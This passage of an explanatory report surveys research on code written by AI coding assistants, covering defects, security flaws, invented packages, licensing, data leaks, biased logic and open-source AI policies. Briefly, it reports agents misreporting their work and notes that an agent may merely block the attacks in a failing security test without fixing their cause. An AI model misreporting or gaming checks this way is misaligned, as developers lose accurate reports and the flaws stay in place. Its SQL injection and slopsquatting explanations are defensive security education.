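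Most of the problems (89 per cent) were "code smells", signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables or ignored errors. Only 6 per cent could make a program fail, and the rest concerned security. The 28,931 problems that could cause a failure came from just 1,650 commits, an average of about 18 each. More than four fifths of these problems were undefined names, partly because static analysis is good at finding them but cannot detect when an assistant has misunderstood a request.

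Assistants' commits also removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but they added more potential failures than they removed. Of the problems assistants introduced, 22.7 per cent were still in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for problems less than three months old and those more than nine months old. This would make sense if projects fix most problems early and leave the rest alone, though the two age groups consist of different commits.

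Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on human commits, so their figures cannot show whether assistants write worse code than people. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) come closer to an answer in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They used difference-in-differences to compare 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adoption increased static analysis warnings by 30 per cent and code complexity, a score that rises as code becomes harder to follow, by 42 per cent. Projects also added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but that gain was gone after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity remained.

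Much of the increase came from having more code. In a second analysis that adjusted for the size of the codebase, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9 per cent higher than in comparable projects. Each line was not clearly worse, but the maintainers had more lines to look after. The same analysis linked higher complexity to slower development later.

The researchers identified adopters by a Cursor settings file in the repository, which does not show how much anyone used the tool. Some of the comparison projects probably used other assistants, which would shrink the measured effect. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not carry over to large companies with formal review. The models behind Cursor have also changed completely since the study.

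### How thoroughly developers read generated code

Reading the code is the main check for broken rules and poor maintainability, and developers report doing it unevenly. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on 1,149 developers in October 2025, 48 per cent completely agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, and another 27 per cent somewhat agreed. Sonar's headline figure leaves out the second group, and the company sells software that checks code, so it benefits if people think developers check too little. The survey also found that 38 per cent thought reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27 per cent thought it takes less.

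Wu and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also asked their 203 agent users how they review the results. Of these users, 63 per cent said they compare the output with the requirements and 56 per cent said they inspect the changed lines, which leaves 44 per cent who did not report inspecting the changes. One likely reason is the volume of code, since 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce, and 55 per cent found it difficult to review changes that were large or spanned several files.

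*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker instead of self-reports to record how developers read code labeled as written by a language model. As the title indicates, the label led them to spend more time on the code without examining it more thoroughly. Developers who know their eyes are being tracked may read more carefully than they would on a busy workday.

Project records suggest that some code goes unread. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of repositories in which many pull requests from agents received no human review. But the records show only comments and approvals, so a developer may have read the code before submitting it.

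### Which errors have become rarer

Newer models make fewer of the errors that a machine can detect. The clearest case is invented packages, because Churilov tested newer models with the same questions that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2023 and 2024. In the earlier study, 21.7 per cent of the packages named by freely downloadable models did not exist, compared with 5.2 per cent for commercial models. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only downloadable model in Churilov's test, was 4.8 per cent. The best commercial models have not improved. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 3.59 per cent in the earlier study, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 3.63 per cent in Churilov's.

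AI models' advice on upgrading packages has also become more reliable, though perhaps less useful. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* extends an earlier test of GPT-5, which covered 36,870 upgrade recommendations, to several other models. Newer models recommended fewer nonexistent versions, but about one recommendation in 16 still named one, according to the trade site Compare the Cloud. They also more often advised making no change, which avoids this error but can leave an outdated package in place. Sonatype sells package management tools, so it benefits from evidence that models manage packages badly.

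In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the rate of developer complaints fell over time, while broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of those that remained. These errors did not necessarily become more frequent, but they declined more slowly than the others, if they declined at all.

METR's results for individual models show a similar shift. Maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed, and maintainers objected only to their code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Test results may have improved first because the automatic checks used in reinforcement learning are easier to build for crashes than for clumsy code.

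Even a low error rate adds up when nobody corrects the work along the way. The tasks in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues average about eight steps. Each step is a request that builds on the agent's earlier code and has a time limit of two to four hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5 per cent of its attempts. A success rate of 82 per cent per step would produce that result if all steps were equally hard and independent of one another. Real steps are neither, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a developer would get much further with the same model by checking the code after each request and having faults corrected before making the next one.

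## Checking for security flaws

When developers check an agent's work after each request, they mostly see how the code behaves when people use it as intended. A security flaw, or vulnerability, lets someone make the program do something unintended, such as reveal other people's records. Developers rarely mention attackers in their requests, and tests based on those requests rarely cover attacks, so a program can do everything the developer asked and still be insecure.

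### A donation search that exposes every donor

Suppose the charity wants donors who have logged in to search their past donations by campaign. A coding assistant writes this function:

```
def find_donations(db, donor_id, campaign):
    query = ("SELECT date, amount FROM donations "
             f"WHERE donor_id = {donor_id} AND campaign = '{campaign}'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

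The function puts whatever the donor typed between single quotation marks in a database command. A search for "Winter appeal" returns the right donations, so a test with that name passes. But an attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the search text early, and then add a condition that is true of every record. The database treats that condition as part of the command and returns every donor's donations. Programmers call this SQL injection. An honest donor may also run into the flaw, because the apostrophe in "St John's appeal" makes the search fail.

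The repair sends the command and the values separately:

```
    query = ("SELECT date, amount FROM donations "
             "WHERE donor_id = ? AND campaign = ?")
    return db.execute(query, (donor_id, campaign)).fetchall()
```

The database now treats whatever the user types only as a name to look for. Both versions return the same rows for "Winter appeal", so testing with that name doesn't show the difference between them. The test needs a quotation mark or an apostrophe, either in an ordinary search such as "St John's appeal" or in a simulated attack.

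The repair does not address where `donor_id` comes from. If the page takes it from the web address instead of the login, any donor can read someone else's history by changing the number in the address. No single line would look wrong, but the code would break an unwritten rule that donors may see only their own donations.

### Scoring function and security on the same tasks

*BaxBench* (2025) tests models on 392 tasks based on 28 applications that run on a web server. Functional tests check whether each program works, then ready-made attacks, such as SQL injection, try to break it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that even the leading reasoning models of the time wrote applications with exploitable flaws.

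Later tests used real projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, for 57 per cent of the tasks, but only 11.8 per cent of its solutions were also secure.

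The agents of 2026 write far more code that works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven programming languages, derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. Between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the solutions worked, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share that both worked and resisted the benchmark's attacks, at 25.1 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 24.7 per cent. The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, which sells security tools, shows a similar gap for April 2026, with top scores of 84.9 per cent for function and 24 per cent for security.

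The researchers picked tasks where a vulnerability had already occurred, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured the hardest, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose only features that a person had already got wrong, so human programmers would also score zero on them. The experiments therefore cannot show whether agents write less secure code than people. They do show that working code is poor evidence of secure code, and that a model can get better at writing working code without improving as much at security. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many of the 186 tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of its working solutions that were secure was only about 1.3 times as high. In the other two agents tested, the newer model was no more secure than the older one.

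How often the models wrote secure code depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Across the six models combined, Wu, Ge and colleagues found that 34 per cent of attempts produced working and secure code when the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. The share was 24 per cent for injection, 18 per cent for access control (which covers the `donor_id` mistake), and below 1 per cent when the program had to withhold information from a response. A careful programmer checks the length of a list out of habit, but nobody can tell from the code alone which details a donor may see.

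An AI coding assistant can test its work carefully and still miss a serious security flaw. In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote an import service that reads uploaded files. It also wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a fault in how the service handled damaged archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a standard file reader that lets an uploaded file determine which objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same reader.

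### Copying flaws from existing code

Coding assistants can spread vulnerabilities by following a project's conventions, which developers encourage them to do in context files. Sun and colleagues removed security-critical passages from five real C and C++ projects and had agents rewrite them. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was not. When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91 to 42 per cent.

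The effect was much smaller when the existing code had no connection to the task. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of working and secure web applications by 3.4 points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4. Telling agents to follow the existing style strengthened both effects. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code usually reduced the harm from insecure code, but it also reduced the benefit of good examples. If the charity's older pages all build queries by pasting text together, repairing them protects those pages and gives the agent a better pattern for the next one.

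### The developer's confidence

These experiments did not include developers. The best-known study that did is by Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford, published in 2023. *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (The AI Downside, 2026) recounts that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that their code was secure. The assistant was an early suggestion tool, so the study is weak evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is today.

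Researchers have since mostly tested models and agents without developers. The security company Veracode reports that models passed an average of 56 per cent of its security tasks in 2026, against 55 per cent a year earlier (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68 per cent. Such tests cannot replace Perry's, because a developer reviewing the code may correct the flaws or accept them. Overconfidence depends more on people than on the model, so it may well persist among developers using newer tools.

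### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI

Mining studies can show whether such flaws reach real software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from public security advisories, which are notices about vulnerabilities in released software. For each advisory, it finds the commit that fixed the flaw, uses the repository's history to find the commit that introduced it, and searches that earlier commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools. It then uses a language model to check whether that commit really caused the vulnerability.

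Of 46,831 advisories from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 to AI-written code and rated 43 of those high or critical. These figures don't establish that AI-written code accounts for only one in 600 advisories, because the tracker could follow a fix for just 24 per cent of them and developers can remove the signatures that identify AI-written code. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the count is a lower bound. The agent OpenClaw, for example, had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

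InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Some of the rise is probably due to more AI-written code being in use, and some is due to OpenClaw, which accounted for five of the ten latest entries on the tracker's page in late March.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) uses a detector instead of signatures to classify code as human or AI-written. It covers the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. Nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects, which suggests that their developers used the same models. People still wrote most of the core logic and the security settings. The detector can mislabel code, so this method misses fewer cases but includes some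 false ones.

Applications that AI wrote almost entirely look much worse. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 applications that were live on the internet. In each project, the first commit and at least 90 per cent of all commits and lines carried the signature of Claude Code or Lovable. The study found at least one vulnerability in 91 per cent of the applications, and an average of about six per application across all 200. Two thirds of the flaws were of high or critical severity. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not control who could see it. The study did not compare these applications with small ones written by people, many of which might do badly too.

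### When an attacker registers an invented package

When AI models invent a package name, the installation usually just fails. But an attacker can ask the same models for code, collect the names they invent, and publish harmful packages under those names. A developer who then follows the models' suggestion installs the attacker's code, which can run with the developer's access to files and passwords. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", as *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) notes.

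The attack requires little money and no special access. Anyone with an email address can publish on the main Python and JavaScript registries, and Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of that study costs about $1,160. Each of the five models Churilov tested invented at most about one in 20 of the packages it named. But all five invented 104 of the same names, so a single harmful package published under one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies.

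Attackers have so far used few of these names. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026, which offered a chance to see whether anyone would exploit it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1 per cent. Names on the public list were registered no more often than the others, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to defenders who registered the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

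Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have published it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong package names suggested by small models running on a developer's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages. A developer should compare the name with the software's official documentation and check the package's age and publisher. Teams that use agents can limit installation to an approved list.

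### What each check catches

| Check | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for secure code | Mistakes the model knows how to avoid, such as an unsafe file reader | Rules that nobody has stated |
| Automatic scanner | Familiar patterns, such as a query built from pasted text, and packages with published flaws | Missing permission checks and other flaws without a recognisable pattern |
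| Second model as reviewer | Flaws that only show when one follows data through several files | Rules the model has not been given; it also raises false alarms |
| Human specialist | Wrong decisions about who may see or do what | Code the specialist has no time to read |

Asking a model for secure code takes little effort and helps more than it used to. Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence requesting secure code and repeated their test with four models. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points for two others, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The code worked almost as often as before. In the 2025 experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, even naming the exact type of weakness to avoid had raised Claude 4 Sonnet's share only from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent, though the tasks differ, so the comparison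 is loose. A reminder still did almost nothing for flaws that expose information, which fits the idea that the model lacks the relevant security rule rather than the skill to apply it.

A scanner would probably flag the charity's first query, because programmers have made that mistake for decades. It applies the same rules to every change, so it is a good check to run automatically on every pull request. But it has no basis for flagging `donor_id`, since taking a number from a web address is normal for, say, a public events page.

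Models can often find security flaws in their own code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 70 per cent of cases. All of that code was vulnerable, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms. A different model may do better, because models have different weaknesses. In a study of six agents by Wu, Ge and colleagues, the best single agent wrote secure solutions for 25 per cent of the tasks, but 44 per cent of the tasks had a secure solution from at least one agent. That result is for writing code, though, and may not hold for reviewing it.

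The best evidence on false alarms comes from Deng and colleagues, who used AI to search their 200 applications for security flaws. Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125. Another agent then traced each suspected flaw through the code and tried a harmless version of the attack, which reduced the list to 1,287. Human reviewers confirmed 1,186 of these. A little over half of the merged reports were real, compared with more than nine in ten of those that remained after the agent's checks. A developer who asks a model for a security review should also ask for a demonstration of each flaw on a test copy.

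No model finds every security flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on *DeepsecBench*, a test by the web hosting company Vercel, with 35.58, presumably out of 100. The score combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost about $56.

AI tools can also repair flaws. Liu and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot introduced a flaw in the hysteria2 project that risked letting attackers run their own commands, and how a later commit written with Copilot's help removed it. Sun and colleagues used Claude Code to repair the web applications for their experiment, guided by repairs that people had written for each type of flaw. They read every change to make sure it removed the cause rather than just blocking the attacks in the tests, then ran all the tests again. An agent given only a failing security test may just block the attacks in that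 test, because that is easier than removing the cause.

The charity can cover the low-cost part of security checking with a reminder in the context file and a scanner on every pull request. A second model should review changes that involve logins, payments or uploaded files. The specialist's time is best spent on the rules, which the charity can then turn into tests. For example, a test could log in as one fictional donor, request another's history, and pass only if the site refuses.

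## Licences, confidential data and responsibility for the code

A change can pass every test and security check and still be something a team should not share. It may copy another programmer's work or treat some users unfairly, or the developer may have sent private records to an AI company while writing it. Surveys measure how common these worries are, but not how often the problems occur. Respondents in the survey by Santos and colleagues mentioned legal and ethical problems, and in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey 81 per cent were concerned about the security and privacy of data when using agents. A team can turn each worry into a question to answer before sharing the code.

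### Does the code copy someone else's work?

A model can reproduce code it was trained on, even though it stores numbers rather than files. If the same passage appears in thousands of repositories, training makes each next token very likely, and a developer who types the first line may get the rest word for word. Soon after GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, a programmer got it to produce a famous function from the game Quake III with the original comments, followed by the wrong licence.

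Most open-source licences allow copying on certain conditions. One of the most common is attribution. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, a US appeals court opinion, Miller (2026) describes this as including the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code. The MIT licence requires little more. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, also requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to offer the source code of the whole program under the same licence. Running the program on one's own server does not count as distribution, so the charity could use a copied GPL function on its own website. Giving the system to sister charities in other countries probably would count.

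Close copying seems to be rare in ordinary use. GitHub checked 453,780 suggestions that Copilot made to its own employees in 2021 and found 41 clear cases of a long passage repeated from the training data, about one per ten weeks of a developer's work. Most of these passages appear in many repositories. *LiCoEval* (Weiwei Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models by asking them to complete real open-source functions from their names and descriptions, which makes copying more likely. Even among the best models, 0.88 to 2.01 per cent of the results were strikingly similar to existing code, and most models failed to give the right licence. Neither figure describes the agents of 2026, which write far more code per task.

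Some assistants can block suggestions that match public code. These filters catch exact copies but can miss copies with renamed variables, so a licence scanner is a useful second check on any code that will leave the organisation. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output if they keep its filters on. The promise covers legal costs, but the customer may still have to replace the code.

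### The case against GitHub Copilot

In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot and OpenAI's Codex could reproduce their code without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms. They relied on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts removing such information from copyrighted works. The trial judge dismissed this claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that the tools were likely to produce work identical to theirs (Law360, *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, 2024).

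The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026, but for a different reason. It accepted that the programmers faced a plausible risk of injury, and their complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" copies. But Miller reasoned that a tool that generates new code without a copyright notice has not removed the notice from an existing copy. The programmers also had an "input" theory of how the companies broke the law, but the court declined to consider it because they had not raised it in time.

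Two claims for breach of contract remain, and the appeal did not decide them. They concern violations of open-source licences, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

Two groups that had filed briefs in the case welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) called it a big win for programmers because it stops a narrow rule from becoming a broad new source of liability. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, sided with GitHub but warns in *Doe v. Github* that the decision is not a blanket defence. AI-generated code can still infringe copyright, and a close resemblance can still be evidence that somebody removed a notice. The surviving case concerns only the companies that make the tools, so it does not settle whether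 a developer who publishes a copied function is liable to the original author.

### Who owns code that a machine wrote?

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in code that a machine wrote on its own. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to count as the author of the output. People who use AI can still claim "their own contributions" to a work, according to Office guidance quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a programmer's blog. Someone who registers a work that mixes human and AI material should claim only the human-authored parts, or the way they selected and arranged the material.

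Suppose an agent writes a 600-line payments page for a charity from a three-sentence request, and a developer then rewrites 80 of the lines. The charity can claim copyright in those 80 lines and perhaps in the overall arrangement. It probably has no copyright in the other 520, so it could not stop someone who lawfully obtained them from reusing them. AI companies commonly assign their rights in the output to the customer, but this does not give the charity copyright in those lines if none exists.

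This matters for open source because a licence such as the GPL is enforceable only if someone holds copyright in the code. LPAR argues that if the Linux kernel stops recording which code AI wrote, nobody will be able to enforce the GPL on it in the US. That overstates the risk, because people wrote much of the kernel before these tools existed, and that code is still under copyright. For new code, however, missing records would make it harder to show which parts a person wrote.

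Companies are adapting by documenting what their engineers contributed, keeping people involved in valuable projects, and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. A trade secret needs no human author, but it lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so protection depends partly on what developers send to their coding assistants.

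### What leaves the company in a prompt?

The models behind most coding assistants run on an AI company's servers, and everything in the context window goes there. Suppose a developer asks an agent why some donors receive two receipts. The agent opens a settings file that contains the database password, then runs a query that prints the names, email addresses and donations of 200 donors. The scaffold sends the password and the donors' details to the AI company, even though the developer's question contained no confidential data.

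In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools on its devices. News reports showed that the code had left Samsung, but not that ChatGPT had repeated it to anyone else. A model trained on customers' prompts could repeat them to other users, but this risk is much less well documented than that of employees sending confidential code to the provider.

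| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off training | The use of prompts to improve later models | The AI company still receives and stores the data |
| Short or zero retention | How long the company keeps the data | Legal duties and abuse checks may create exceptions |
| A business contract | What the company may do with the data | The customer has to trust the company to comply |
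| Blocking files and using made-up records | What enters the context window | The agent may find the same data in a log or another file |
| Running a model on one's own computers | What goes to an outside company | The model is usually weaker, and the team must secure it |

The type of account can matter more than the product in determining how a developer's data is handled. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts unless the user turned this off, and would keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers. A developer using Claude Code through a personal subscription and a colleague using a company account may therefore send the same file under different terms.

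A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan or those with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

The database of made-up donors protects the charity's live records and also keeps donors' details out of the assistant's context window. If the charity has to include real records, European data protection law requires a written contract with any company that processes them on its behalf.

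### Does the code treat people unfairly?

Suppose the charity also gives hardship grants, and a developer asks an assistant for a function that picks out the applicants in greatest need. Each applicant's record contains income, number of dependants, age and gender. The assistant writes:

```
def qualifies(person):
    return (person.income < 20000
            and person.dependants > 0
            and person.age < 60)
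```

Nobody asked for an age limit. The model may have added one because age was in the record and similar code often has such a rule. Take two applicants who each earn 12,000 euros and support one grandchild. The one aged 45 gets the grant, while the one aged 67 does not. A test with applicants in their thirties would pass. A better test compares two people who differ in age alone:

```
def test_age_makes_no_difference():
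    younger = Person(income=12000, dependants=1, age=45)
    older = Person(income=12000, dependants=1, age=67)
    assert qualifies(younger) == qualifies(older)
```

The assistant's code fails this test. It would pass if the last condition required applicants not to draw a pension, but that rule would exclude many of the same people. To find such a stand-in for age, the charity would have to run the function on past applications and compare how many older and younger applicants qualify. It must also decide which attributes the function may use, since there is a good reason to ask for age when a grant is for young carers.

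Dong Huang, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2023) used paired tests of this kind in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*. They asked five models from 2023 to write code for tasks that involved decisions about people. Depending on the model, between 13 and 49 per cent of the code treated people differently by gender. Rewording the prompt did little to prevent this, but showing the model which tests had failed helped a great deal. In one comparison, this feedback reduced GPT-4's share of biased code from 59.9 to 4.8 per cent.

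The researchers chose tasks that made this mistake likely, so the figures do not apply to code in general, and newer models may do better. The study also examined only the generated code, so it does not show how much of it anyone used on real applicants. A team that writes software to make decisions about people can address the problem with little effort by listing the attributes that must not affect the decision and writing one paired test for each.

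### Who answers for the code?

An assistant cannot sign a contract or pay compensation, so responsibility falls on the people and organisations that use it. The organisation that sells the software is usually responsible to customers for it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for certain kinds of harm even if it was not at fault. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

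Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to write their own rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies for contributors in 245 of them, or about 12 per cent. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9 per cent forbid it. About two thirds demand substantial human involvement, such as review or testing, and 43.4 per cent explicitly make the human contributor accountable.

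The table compares six projects and an open-acceptance template from *AI Contribution Policies*, ai-policy.dev's collection of ready-made rules. Gentoo and Fedora are versions of Linux, and NetBSD is a separate operating system. QEMU imitates a computer's hardware in software, and LLVM provides building blocks for compilers.

| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Forbidden by a council vote in April 2024 | None, as there is nothing to disclose |
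| NetBSD | Needs written approval from the core team, under a 2024 rule | Part of asking for approval |
| QEMU | Limited acceptance since December 2026, after a full ban | A label on the parts AI helped with |
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person reviews it and takes responsibility | Maintainers agreed in October 2026 to drop the required tag |
| LLVM | Allowed if the contributor has read it and can answer questions | The contributor names the tool |
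| Fedora | Allowed if the contributor takes responsibility, under an October 2025 policy | Required when a significant part comes unchanged from the tool |
| "AI Allowed" template | Allowed, including submissions by agents | Not required |

### Why projects ban AI-written code, and why some stop

Gentoo's council gave copyright, quality and ethics as its reasons. NetBSD presumes that generated code is "tainted", meaning that it may carry someone else's copyright. QEMU's ban rested on a more exact legal argument about the Developer Certificate of Origin, which contributors to QEMU and the Linux kernel sign to certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. In *docs*, the 2025 patch that introduced the ban, Berrangé argued that nobody could credibly sign this for AI output while its licensing status was in dispute. Berrangé also described the rule as a starting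 point: "It's best to start strict and safe, then relax."

Less than a year later, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed relaxing the ban, noting that it had been easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable on its own. The new rules, reported in OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), make contributors responsible for generated code and leave large changes for a later decision. Only people may open pull requests, report problems or write to maintainers, although they may use AI to correct their grammar. The law is hardly clearer than in 2025, so better tools probably explain the reversal more than any answer to Berrangé's objection does.

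Other projects are moving both towards and away from bans on AI-generated code. In November 2026, Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban with a policy that aims to reduce AI-generated contributions but allows exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). In the mapping project QGIS, nyalldawson proposed a strict ban in autumn 2026 in *Add QEP428*. Policies are also new and still changing. Of 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and their projects had already revised about half of them.

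Some projects restrict AI contributions for reasons unrelated to the law. The Godot Foundation, which makes a game engine, complains of the extra reviewing work in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026). It adds that reviewers volunteer partly to teach newcomers who may become maintainers, and they lose that reward when their feedback goes to a machine. LLVM forbids the use of AI on tasks labelled "good first issue" for a similar reason, although it accepts AI-written code elsewhere.

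### Making a person responsible

The Linux kernel and LLVM regulate the contributor more than the tool. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may sign the certificate of origin. That person must review all the generated code, ensure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. An agent that looks for bugs must try to demonstrate any that aren't trivial, write a fix and state what it could not test, but it must never send anything itself. LLVM regards the contributor as the author and requires them to read everything before asking others to. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted this policy after an increase in low-value AI-assisted contributions during 2025.

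Even an expert who takes responsibility for AI-generated code needs someone else to review it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, compares banning AI to banning text editors and simply expects kernel developers to "understand what they are doing", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). In October 2026, Torvalds posted a set of his own kernel patches for which Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation. Reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order, and Torvalds passed further work to another developer.

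Making a person responsible works less well for copyright. A contributor can check what the code does, but cannot know whether the model reproduced it from a repository they have never seen. Their signature identifies whom to ask, but it does not remove the uncertainty that led to QEMU's ban. A project with an open policy such as "AI Allowed" accepts the same legal risk and relies on its ordinary rules and reviews to keep out bad code. Contributors have somewhat less paperwork, but reviewers must judge for themselves how carefully anyone has read the change.

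### Whether contributors should disclose AI use

Just under half of the policies in the study by Hora and colleagues require disclosure, and 4.6 per cent explicitly say it is not needed. The rules differ on what to disclose, such as the tool's name or how much it contributed, and many are vague about when disclosure is required. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) gives the example of Docusaurus, which asks contributors to say if a "significant portion" of their code is AI-generated but does not define the term.

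The Linux kernel's first rules on AI asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces these rules to a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, had the tag shortened in July so that it no longer named the model, arguing that the names were free advertising and of little use. Discussion of the change revealed that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

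At their summit on 8 October 2026, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. They still want contributors to explain how they produced a patch, but in the covering message rather than the permanent record of changes, according to the report quoted by LPAR. A week later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal, so the written rule may have changed after the practice did.

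Opponents of disclosing AI use argue that nobody can verify it, that honest contributors may face prejudice, and that the same person is responsible for the code either way. One ai-policy.dev template forbids disclosure notes while requiring full human ownership. Supporters argue that labels help a project find affected code after it has been merged, for example if a court rules against a particular tool or a model turns out to repeat the same security flaw. Researchers also depend on these labels for mining studies.

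A small team can get most of this benefit with one line in each pull request, such as "Agent wrote the import code and its tests; I rewrote the tax rules." The line helps the reviewer decide where to look first and records which parts a person wrote, in case the charity needs to claim copyright in them.

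## Reviewing and merging the extra code

A note about which code an agent wrote helps the reviewer of a single pull request, but it doesn't reduce the number of pull requests waiting, which grows when developers produce code faster than their colleagues can read it. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that developers open at least 25 per cent more pull requests than before they adopted AI coding tools, and 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

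### How a backlog builds up

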